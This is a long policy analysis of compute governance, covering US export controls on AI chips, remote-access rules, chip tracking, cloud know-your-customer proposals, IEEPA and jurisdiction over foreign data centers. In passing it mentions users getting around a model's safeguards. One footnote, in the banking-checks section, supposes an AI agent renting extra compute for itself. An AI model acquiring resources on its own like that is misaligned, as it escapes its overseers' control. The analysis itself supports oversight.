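An application for a large shipment of chips should tell BIS roughly how big a foreign cluster will be and who will own it. BIS reviews the parties involved and the risk that the chips will end up in China or in military use, according to a legal advisory on Mondaq (2026). It can then make its approval conditional on things that no general statute requires.

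Export licenses can carry detailed conditions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for certain chips going to China and Macau, and began to judge each application on its merits (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The rule limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The recipient must also screen its customers rigorously so that unauthorized parties can't use the chips remotely. According to the Federal Register summary, the recipient must demonstrate adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance.

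To check compliance with the 50% cap, BIS needs to know how many of those chips the exporter has sold in the United States, which it would not normally know. The figure would be a national total for one product, with no list of buyers or sites, but a monitor could compare it with its own count of American clusters.

BIS can test some of these conditions much more easily than others. It can compare a shipping total with the manufacturer's accounts, and a laboratory can measure a chip, but US officials cannot easily tell whether a data center in China is turning away the customers it is supposed to refuse. The conditions may also matter less in practice than on paper. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that NVIDIA told investors in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200 chips, the most advanced model the government allows it to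 sell to China.

### Trusted data centers and the Gulf deals

Individual licenses are slow for a company that buys chips continually, so BIS has sometimes offered standing permission to foreign buyers it trusts, which it calls validated end users. Companies in the program have long had to accept visits from US officials, who check how the companies use their purchases.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended this authorization to data centers. A foreign data center that met certain prerequisites could receive nearly everything it needed on the Commerce Control List, including AI chips, without a separate license for each shipment. A monitor would learn more this way if the initial vetting and later checks were thorough, because a license application describes a cluster before it is built, while an official who returns each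 year can see what is there. But BIS no longer receives an application for every shipment, so if the checks are poor it will know less than before.

The scheme lasted about two years. BIS revised it in January 2025 as part of a much larger rule, and new security obligations for its members were to begin in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). By then BIS had said it would not enforce the larger rule. The November 2026 rule abolished the data center scheme.

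In May 2025, the United States made deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that served a similar purpose. Officials had worried for years about chips being diverted from the region. According to the advisory on Mondaq, the deals allowed large exports of advanced chips in return for strict security and reporting requirements on a select group of end users. A government that badly wants chips will accept terms it would otherwise resist from a foreign regulator, which makes such deals one of the more promising ways to learn about clusters abroad. But the requirements apply only to the selected companies, so they reveal little about nearby data centers that bought their chips some other way.

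Holland &amp; Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to the UAE, unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. The government therefore still has a list of companies it trusts, but it has closed the general scheme through which any foreign data center could apply to join one.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

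The larger rule of January 2025 was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. It would have required a license, with some exceptions, to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. It sorted countries into tiers, with the easiest access for close allies, the hardest for arms-embargoed countries, and most of the world in between. The rule also placed export controls on the learned parameters, or weights, of the most advanced closed models, which are models whose developers don't publish the weights.

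For a few months, the United States was on course to have something close to a register of large AI clusters abroad, because most would have needed a license or an exception, and both create records. Companies generally had until May 15, 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took 18 months. In the meantime, the abandoned rule remained in the regulations, and companies could not be sure which parts of it still reflected BIS's views, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out.

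The replacement is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on November 19, 2026 as an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027. The rule formally ends the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights.

Instead of worldwide licensing, the rule has two narrower requirements that directly affect data centers. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a license, on the ground that chips sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. It also requires a license for chips going to any data center in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. The rule also tightens controls on chip factories,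 so some foreign chip designers now need approval before a factory can deliver their most advanced products.

This rule will give BIS much less information about data centers abroad than the Diffusion Rule would have. For example, the Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement would have covered chips going to the Start Campus site at Sines, Portugal, unless an exception applied. The supplier now needs no license unless the site will provide a large amount of computing to customers from a restricted country. It must still obtain evidence that the data center checks its customers, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects suppliers to keep records of those checks. But the supplier doesn't have to give BIS the records until BIS asks for them.

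BIS has better access to information about data centers in the five new countries. A license application for new chips at DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia would have to name the parties, which Epoch AI's database does not do. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the license requirement, but only if someone reports the shipments. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) states that the American recipient must report monthly, whereas Morrison Foerster states that whoever exports or transfers the chips must report. Either way, BIS should receive regular reports on American-owned clusters in Johor, Malaysia, that it does not receive on American-owned clusters in Ohio.

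The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, an unusual origin for a rule. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. If so, BIS may not have wanted the job it now has of reading the reports and processing the licenses.

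### The Chip Security Act

An export license records where a chip is supposed to go, but smugglers can send it elsewhere. In November 2025, the Justice Department charged three Chinese nationals with smuggling chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, and a separate case in 2026 involved servers and chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

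The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require that advanced AI chips sent abroad come with a way to track their location or monitor inventory, so that officials could detect diversion to countries such as China. Chip manufacturers would have to report credible information that their products had been diverted. The department would also study further safeguards against theft and misuse.

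The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate put a version into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The draft also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had worked with legislators on the details without endorsing the bills.

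By early December, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. Eastland reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three measures in the final defense bill, and that on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. The final text had not appeared, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the prospects are good. But an earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the 2025 defense bill after NVIDIA lobbied against it with White House support.

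The industry had objected that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. On November 30, NVIDIA said it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI) to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where the chips are for US government audits. The objection is harder to sustain now that NVIDIA is making tracking a condition of sale, although tracking cooperative customers' chips is easier than tracking smuggled ones.

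If the tracking works, the Act would be more useful to a monitor than the license, because it would turn a one-time statement about a shipment into a continuing record. Together, these records would show where American AI chips are located abroad, but not who is renting them. They would not cover chips that stay in the United States, since the requirement applies only to exports.

### Why a company that only hosts chips may be liable

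The advisory on Mondaq warns colocation operators, including those outside the United States, that it may no longer be safe to assume export controls are their tenants' problem. Many operators assumed this for years because their tenants buy the chips.

The EAR apply to an item wherever it goes. Anyone, American or foreign, violates them by proceeding with a transaction knowing that an export violation has occurred or will occur. Besides buying and selling, the prohibited dealings include storing, using and servicing an item. An operator that powers and cools a rack of smuggled chips is arguably doing at least two of these.

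Much then depends on what the operator knows, and knowledge is defined so broadly that an operator that suspects a tenant and decides not to ask would struggle to plead ignorance. The advisory recommends that operators find out which chips they host, who owns them, who can use them and for what purpose. A monitor would want to know nearly the same things. The November rule gives owners and operators of overseas data centers another reason to check, because they may themselves need a license if chips already on the site start serving customers from restricted countries.

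The civil fine for breaking export controls can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, illegally transferring 1,000 chips could bring a $60 million fine. Criminal violations can carry up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also deny a company the right to deal in US exports, which would cut a data center off from American chips.

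These threats should lead hosts to collect better information, but they don't create a duty to report it. A careful operator will put its findings in a compliance file, and BIS will see that file only if it investigates. Hosts also have little reason to investigate an American tenant that bought its chips in the United States for its own use there, because nobody exported anything.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

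BIS had applied export controls mainly to hardware until June 2026, when the government used them on two AI models. Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to only a few dozen trusted companies and the US government because the model was so good at finding software security flaws. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public after letting the government examine it. Fable 5 was essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards.

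Reports soon appeared that users could get around the safeguards and use Fable 5 to create cybersecurity threats. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using the model and gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), an international law firm. The controls also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to separate American users from foreign ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

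Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On June 26, the government allowed the company to give a limited group of vetted users access to Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say it might collect information about users' citizenship and nationality.

Other companies were also affected. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over losing access. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. In July, OpenAI received approval for a wider launch.

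### Was the order legal?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank politically opposed to the Trump administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration has taken control over the release of AI models without explicit authority from Congress. It notes that the president's June 2 order on voluntary model reviews disclaimed any intention of creating "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement"; ten days later, the Commerce Department was deciding who could use a model.

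The second point is politically embarrassing but legally weak. The disclaimer limits what that section of the June 2 order authorizes, not the broad powers BIS already had under export control law. A company's unpublished software can be subject to the EAR, giving it to a foreign national can be an export even inside the United States, and BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company without notice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer sees the episode as part of BIS's growing reliance on company-specific measures such as "is informed" letters.

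Those powers fit the case poorly, partly because users of Fable 5 never received the model. They sent requests to Anthropic's servers and got answers back. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity falls outside the EAR because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as WilmerHale recalls. That advice was about cloud computing, and BIS could argue that a model's answers sometimes contain controlled technology. But the order applied to all use by foreigners, most of which would have been harmless.

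The order's purpose is also hard to fit under the traditional catch-all controls, which concern missiles, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and certain military uses. The reported danger was that unknown users might mount cyberattacks, so BIS would have needed either to connect that danger to one of those uses or to rely on some other control. Restricting software at all raises a separate free-speech question.

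On balance, an order barring Anthropic from sending the model's weights abroad would have been much easier to defend than one barring foreigners from using the model. Anthropic had the most at stake but did not sue, so it never put the question to a judge. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review.

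### A fast order to a known company

The June case is good evidence that export controls can work quickly. BIS took a year to restrict NVIDIA's modified chips through a general rule, while the Commerce Department took 90 minutes to close off two models. Much of that speed was possible because the government knew to call Anthropic, which ran the models through systems it controlled and was willing to obey. Such an order would do nothing against a developer that nobody had identified, or against a model whose weights were already on other people's computers.

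The case also shows how blunt an order becomes when the recipient lacks information. Americans lost access because Anthropic didn't know which of its users were American. Its new privacy policy suggests one way export controls can lead to monitoring almost by accident. A company that may have to exclude certain people on short notice begins to record who its users are.

The case provides very little evidence about data centers. Commerce didn't need to know where Fable 5 was running, how many chips it used or who owned the building, and the reported terms of the order didn't require Anthropic to disclose any of this. The government had learned about the model in the usual way, from the developer. If Anthropic had been secretly training a successor on rented chips, the June order would not have revealed it.

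### Malaysia's rules on imported chips

A country that imports chips can collect different information from one that exports them, and Malaysia has collected some of both kinds. In July 2025, its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or move US-origin high-performance AI chips through the country. The rule targets smuggling that also concerns the US government, and it gives Malaysian officials a record of declared outgoing shipments.

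A more recent plan would cover the chips that stay in Malaysia. In November 2026, the country's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is a minister's announcement, and its value will depend on the details. But requiring both figures is a good choice, because officials can check one against the other. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about 13 megawatts before cooling and networking, so officials would have reason to question a site that declared that many but drew 40 megawatts.

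The American license and the Malaysian disclosure overlap only partly. BIS learns about the supplier, the buyer and the stated use of chips subject to US law. Malaysia would learn what a building contains, which could include chips from a Chinese manufacturer that never needed a US license. Neither would directly reveal the workload. BIS also gave importing countries a reason to take such rules seriously when it warned in the November rule that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

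The United States could ask its own data centers Malaysia's questions, but it couldn't use the EAR to do it.

### Chips that never leave the country

According to CSET, US export controls don't cover activities that happen entirely within the United States and involve no foreign persons. This excludes much of what a monitor would most like to know about, including the clusters at New Carlisle and Colossus 2. An American company can buy 100,000 chips, install them in Indiana and train a frontier model on them without applying to BIS for an export license. The EAR does cover "in-country" transfers, but the term refers to transfers within a foreign country.

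The controls on US persons come closest to filling the gap, since they can apply without an export. An American cloud company would need a license to help a customer design a biological weapon, wherever the servers were. In December 2022, Congress also allowed BIS to control support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. But these powers cover only particular kinds of help to particular customers, so a company training a general-purpose model for its own use would have nothing to report under them.

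A determined administration might try to get information about domestic clusters by controlling foreign employees' access to technology instead of controlling chips. Frontier developers employ foreign nationals, and BIS could argue that showing them unpublished model technology is an export. It could then grant a license on condition that the developer report on its clusters. Anthropic's response in June suggests that a developer might comply with such a demand even if it doubted the legal basis. But BIS would first have to control the technology, and in November it removed the most obvious basis for doing so, the control on model weights.

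Even then, the condition would bind the developer, not the landlord or the cloud company. Amazon could fill another hall at New Carlisle with chips without having to report it to BIS under the EAR.

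## Customer checks by cloud providers, and data centers abroad

A customer who rents a chip sends code and data to a server and gets results back, while the chip stays in the provider's building. BIS advised for years that selling computing capacity this way was not an export, so a Chinese developer that couldn't legally buy a restricted chip could often rent one.

The Shanghai company INF Tech reportedly rented servers in Indonesia containing about 2,300 NVIDIA chips. According to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, the deal was worth up to $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, also allegedly trained models on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

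Renting makes monitoring harder whatever the customer's nationality, because a cluster's users can change in a day without anything crossing a border. Yet Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that US cloud companies at the time had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips.

### Rented chips under the November rule

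The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap. It requires a license for data centers abroad that serve companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country once those companies have access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones gets the same score for both, and if the scores differ, the higher one counts. The rule therefore avoids the ambiguity in SB 1047's definition of a cluster.

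TechCrunch calculated that about 750 H100s would reach the rule's threshold, according to The Vanguard USA. Fewer than 90 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would reach it. Neither cluster could train a frontier model in a reasonable time. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule will cover many customers who are nowhere near the frontier.

The threshold also applies across "linked data centers" that share work, as Morrison Foerster explains, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one customer's work across several connected sites. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule requires a license even when someone else rents the chips to train models for companies from the restricted countries. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until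 February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies.

To comply, an operator has to find out who ultimately owns its customers. If it refuses to tell its chip supplier who they are, the supplier has to treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. This should produce better records of who uses large clusters abroad. But if INF Tech had rented its 2,300 chips in Virginia, the provider would not need a license under the new rule.

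### The Remote Access Security Act

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not have the power to regulate rented computing. In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and claims that much of this business was already illegal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces that claim to an October 2023 rule against sending chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads those words to include chips that serve a Chinese customer remotely.

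INF Tech's deal fits this reading fairly well, because the operator had a Chinese customer in mind when it bought the chips. The reading fits much less well when a data center bought chips for general use and accepted a Chinese customer a year later. BIS's case is also weaker because, as WilmerHale notes, the agency had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new power.

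That bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes it as a ban on unlicensed remote access by foreign entities. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as a power to extend existing controls to remote use that "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Under the second description, which is more precise, nothing would change for a cloud company until BIS used the power.

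The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced their own version in December 2025. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from IAPS, a think tank that wants BIS to have this authority, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

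The Senate had still not passed either version in mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The prospect of the law has already affected the market. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that NVIDIA will no longer sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. To apply this policy, NVIDIA has to ask its buyers who their customers are. It may soon know more about the users of some Asian clusters than any government does, though it has no general duty to share what it learns.

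### What IEEPA allows

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) offers another way to regulate cloud services, without classifying them as exports. Presidents mostly use IEEPA to impose sanctions.

The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He may then investigate, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He may also require anyone involved to keep full records of those dealings, whether planned, under way or finished, and to hand them over under oath. This last power would matter most for monitoring, since it lets the government collect information without banning anything.

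The need for a foreign interest is a serious limit. A French company that rents 10,000 chips from an American cloud has an interest in the contract, so the government could probably demand records of it. When Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle, however, both companies are American. An administration could point to foreign shareholders, but a small foreign stake in the customer would be a weak basis for calling the computing foreign property.

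The president also may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import and export of "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020, federal judges relied on these exemptions to block restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

Much of what a customer sends to a data center and gets back is probably information, as a book or film is, so a ban on foreigners using an American chatbot would be vulnerable to legal challenge. Time on a chip isn't information in that sense. A duty to record how many chips a foreign customer rents is easier to defend, because the customer can still send and receive whatever it likes.

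### The proposed rule of January 2024

The plan to use IEEPA for customer checks dates to January 19, 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. He issued the order because foreign hackers were renting American servers to hide their locations. It relied on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a duty for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models.

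In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have worked as follows:

1. The rule would bind American providers of "infrastructure as a service", which rent out processing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Foreign companies that resold these services would have to carry out similar checks, and the American provider would be responsible for seeing that they did.

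2. The provider would ask enough about every customer to tell whether the customer, or anyone who ultimately owned it, was foreign. A Chinese company couldn't avoid the checks simply by renting through an American subsidiary.

3. For each foreign customer, the provider would record a name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would have to verify the customer's identity and keep the records for two years after the account closed.

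4. The provider would describe its system to the Commerce Department and certify every year that the system was up to date.

5. If a foreign customer's deal could result in the training of a large model with abilities useful for cyberattacks, the provider would have 15 days to report it. The report would identify the customer and estimate the amount of computation. Biden's order set a provisional line at 10²⁶ operations, and Commerce could change the definition later.

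The provider would have kept the identity records and handed them over only if the Commerce Department asked. The report on large models would have gone to the government automatically, perhaps before the training run had finished. That report would have come from a company other than the developer, and the US government has never had anything else quite like that for rented compute.

Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training but left Trump's own 2021 order in place, so the department could still finalize the identity-check requirement. No final rule appears to have followed. Cloud companies check their customers against sanctions lists because IEEPA sanctions forbid them to serve anyone listed, but an unlisted foreign developer can pass without revealing what it plans to do.

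A new administration could revive the rule, and a recent Supreme Court decision probably wouldn't stop it. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the court held that IEEPA doesn't let a president impose tariffs. The government had argued that the statute's power to "regulate" imports includes tariffs. The majority answered that taxation is a separate power, which Congress grants explicitly when it means to. IEEPA does explicitly grant the power to demand records.

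The decision could still limit broader uses of IEEPA. Three of the six justices in the majority also wanted clear permission from Congress before a president claims a power of great economic importance. Using IEEPA to require licenses for all large-scale cloud computing by foreigners might fail that test. Asking providers for their foreign customers' names is a much smaller step and closer to what presidents have long done under the statute.

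### Borrowing the checks from banks

American banks must identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns them and report suspicious activity. A few months before the proposed rule, Egan and Heim used this system as the model for a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for AI compute, which would cover American customers as well as foreign ones.

Egan and Heim would apply the checks only above a threshold in total FLOP, initially set at about the amount used to train GPT-4. A provider would monitor each account and begin the checks before the customer reached the threshold. In 2023, only a handful of models had been trained with that much compute. Today 10,000 H100s can deliver about 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, close to GPT-4's scale, so a fixed threshold would soon cover far more customers than they intended. Egan and Heim expected this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

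A customer above the threshold would have to provide proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, the identity of anyone who controlled it or owned at least 25%, and a general description of what the compute was for. The provider would check this information against government registers and keep records even of customers it turned away. A footnote adds that an AI agent might try to rent more compute for itself, and that checks should confirm that the customer is a genuine legal entity.

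The provider would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, such as companies with unexplained funding or strong ties to a country of concern. Another warning sign would be a request for far more compute than developers normally use for the most advanced models. This is a good test for a monitor because it could reveal an unusually large training run by a company that raises no other concerns.

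The banking precedent also shows how such a scheme can fail. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also avoided the requirement to report cash transactions above $10,000 by splitting their money into smaller amounts, a practice known as structuring.

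A developer could do something similar with chips by training a model on one cloud until it approached the threshold, then saving the unfinished model and continuing with another provider. Each provider would see an ordinary customer. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, but they warn that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. It would be simpler for every provider to report large customers to one agency, which could add up each customer's use across providers.

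Cost is a weaker objection to customer checks than the financial sector's spending suggests. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but they serve most of the population. Only a few cloud companies can support a frontier training run, and they have few customers who need one.

### What providers already know

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a larger role for compute providers in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Providers would secure models against theft and record how much compute each customer used. They would also verify facts about customers and their work, and in some cases cut off a customer that broke the rules. Governments already use other private companies this way. Airlines, for example, have to check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to some people.

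The case for record keeping is the strongest, because providers already collect most of the information to run their businesses.

| Information | How the provider gets it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Name and payment details | Opening the account | Who is paying, though not always who benefits |
| Number of chips and how they are networked | The customer's order | Whether the customer could run a large training job |
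| Chip-hours | Billing | The most computation the customer could have done |
| Use of the hardware over time | Routine technical monitoring | Probably whether the job is training or inference |
| Code, training data and safety tests | Only with access to the customer's system | What the model learned from and how the developer tested it |

A provider can learn a lot from the order itself. A customer that wants 20,000 chips connected by the fastest available network probably plans to use them all for one job, since smaller groups of chips are enough to serve many separate users. If that customer has said it will only run a finished model, the provider has a reason to ask more questions.

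Heim and colleagues are more cautious about verification. They think providers could develop reliable ways to recognise a frontier training run from billing and basic technical data, but they list customer evasion as an unsolved problem. Providers can't currently confirm which data a customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test without looking at the customer's code and data. Some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing that makes such inspection technically impossible.

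A cloud provider can suspend an account in minutes, whereas a government can't recall a chip after allowing its export. But most of the rules that providers would need for enforcement don't exist. No US law specifies which lawful training runs a provider should stop, and providers would be reluctant to cut off customers worth hundreds of millions of dollars on their own judgement.

Heim and colleagues also want to extend the 2024 proposal to American customers who train frontier models. The purpose is sensible, since most frontier developers are American, but IEEPA could not authorize the extension without a foreign interest.

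### Whose law applies to a data center abroad

A country can claim authority over a data center that is on its territory (the territorial principle) or that one of its companies operates (the nationality principle). The territorial claim is usually easier to enforce because local officials can inspect the building, cut its power or refuse it a permit, while the government of the operator's home country has to work through the company's headquarters.

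The nationality claim could still let the United States regulate many data centers abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 56% by value. Chinese companies' share of the total value was 5%, though this is probably too low because information about projects in China is scarce.

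Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate about half of the rest, the US government could claim authority over roughly three-quarters of the total. That figure is very rough because it treats investment as a measure of computing capacity, the data end in 2024, and the researchers found no operator for 36% of the value. They also count Equinix, a colocation company, as an operator, so the government may get much less information from operators than the figure suggests.

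The US CLOUD Act of 2018 already requires American communications and cloud companies to hand over records under their control, even if they store them overseas. Prosecutors need a subpoena, court order or warrant, normally in a criminal investigation. With a subpoena, they can get a customer's name, means of payment and session times, so the Act would help an investigator who already suspected a particular customer. It doesn't allow an agency to ask every cloud company for a list of its largest users.

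China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires, in broad terms, that Chinese organisations support the state's intelligence work. This requirement could extend to a cluster that a Chinese company runs in Africa or South Asia.

Host countries can resist foreign demands for data. Under EU data protection law, a demand from a foreign court or agency doesn't by itself justify sending personal data abroad. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. China also limits foreign cloud companies' access to servers there. Chinese partners operate the local versions of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, so an American order to Amazon would do little to obtain records held by its Chinese partner.

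A government would provoke fewer legal conflicts if it asked only about companies and the quantity of computing they use, because privacy law protects a director's home address much more strongly than a count of chip-hours. A host country may still object politically to any American monitoring on its soil, however little data it involves. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) quotes a French government commission which complained that Biden's AI order would reinforce "American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere.

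### A cluster in Malaysia

Suppose an American cloud company has a Malaysian subsidiary with 20,000 H100s in Johor, and an Indian AI developer rents all of them. At 40% utilisation, the developer could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days.

The chips enter Malaysia without an individual country-based license because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is American, but the shipments must be reported to BIS. A Malaysian-owned competitor would need a license. BIS would judge its application partly on how well Malaysia's own export controls work, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

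The provider then has to check whether the Indian developer has a Chinese parent company. The developer has none, so the rental needs no license either, and the provider files the result. When the training run begins, the provider knows the customer's name and the number of chip-hours, and could work out within minutes when the run will pass 10²⁶ FLOP, but it has no duty to tell anyone.

| Authority | Why it has a claim | What it could learn |
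|---|---|---|
| BIS | Chips subject to US law, American parent | Number of chips shipped; the customer checks, if it asks |
| US prosecutors | American parent controls the records | Customer's identity, payments and session times, in an investigation |
| Malaysian government | Cluster is on its territory | Chip imports and power use, under its announced plan |
| Indian government | Customer is an Indian company | Whatever Indian law lets it demand from the developer |

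Three governments have a claim to jurisdiction over the run, but none of them receives a report of it. The 2024 proposal might not have produced one either. The 2021 order behind it covered American companies and their foreign branches, but not subsidiaries set up under another country's law. The Johor company would probably not have been covered unless it was reselling its parent's service. An American provider could therefore have avoided a reporting duty by registering a subsidiary in Malaysia.

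If a Chinese company bought the Indian developer halfway through the run, the provider would need a license to continue, because the cluster is more than 25 times the size of the November threshold. BIS would learn about the run from the license application, but only if the provider noticed the sale and obeyed the rule.

Malaysia could fill most of the gap itself. It already plans to ask data centers about chips and power, and it could add a question about any customer using more than a set number of chip-hours. The question would apply to every data center in Malaysia, so it would cover American, Chinese and Malaysian operators equally. However, Malaysia could lose business, because a developer that dislikes the question can rent in a neighbouring country that doesn't ask it.

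### Developers with no provider

Customer checks miss developers that own their clusters, and the checks proposed in SB 1047 would have missed them too. Meta is not a cloud customer when it uses its own Prometheus site, so no cloud company has a reason to ask what it is training there.

Egan and Heim noticed this problem and suggested that large companies might keep equivalent records of their internal use. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer shouldn't escape the rules by describing its computing as internal. Both proposals would need a different duty from a customer check. Companies would usefully report how much compute each large run used, but the government would have no second company's records to compare with those reports.

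Neither IEEPA nor the November rule provides for such a report. To learn about Prometheus, the US government would need a statute that lets it question an American company about equipment the company owns and uses in the United States.

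## Defense production law and the reporting of large clusters

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information from American companies about their own equipment, even if nothing crosses a border and no foreigner is involved. In October 2023, President Biden used it to order the holders of large computing clusters to report them. This is the clearest example of how a government can use a law written for another purpose to monitor data centers.

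### A Korean War statute

Congress passed the Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. Its original seven titles included powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, and settle labor disputes. Congress let four expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Of the three that remain, Title I lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other orders, Title III provides loans and subsidies for industry, and Title VII contains definitions and general powers.

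All these powers serve the "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly widened. It now covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, some assistance to foreign countries, and "any directly related activity". Presidents have used the Act to expand missile production and to speed up deliveries of baby formula (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

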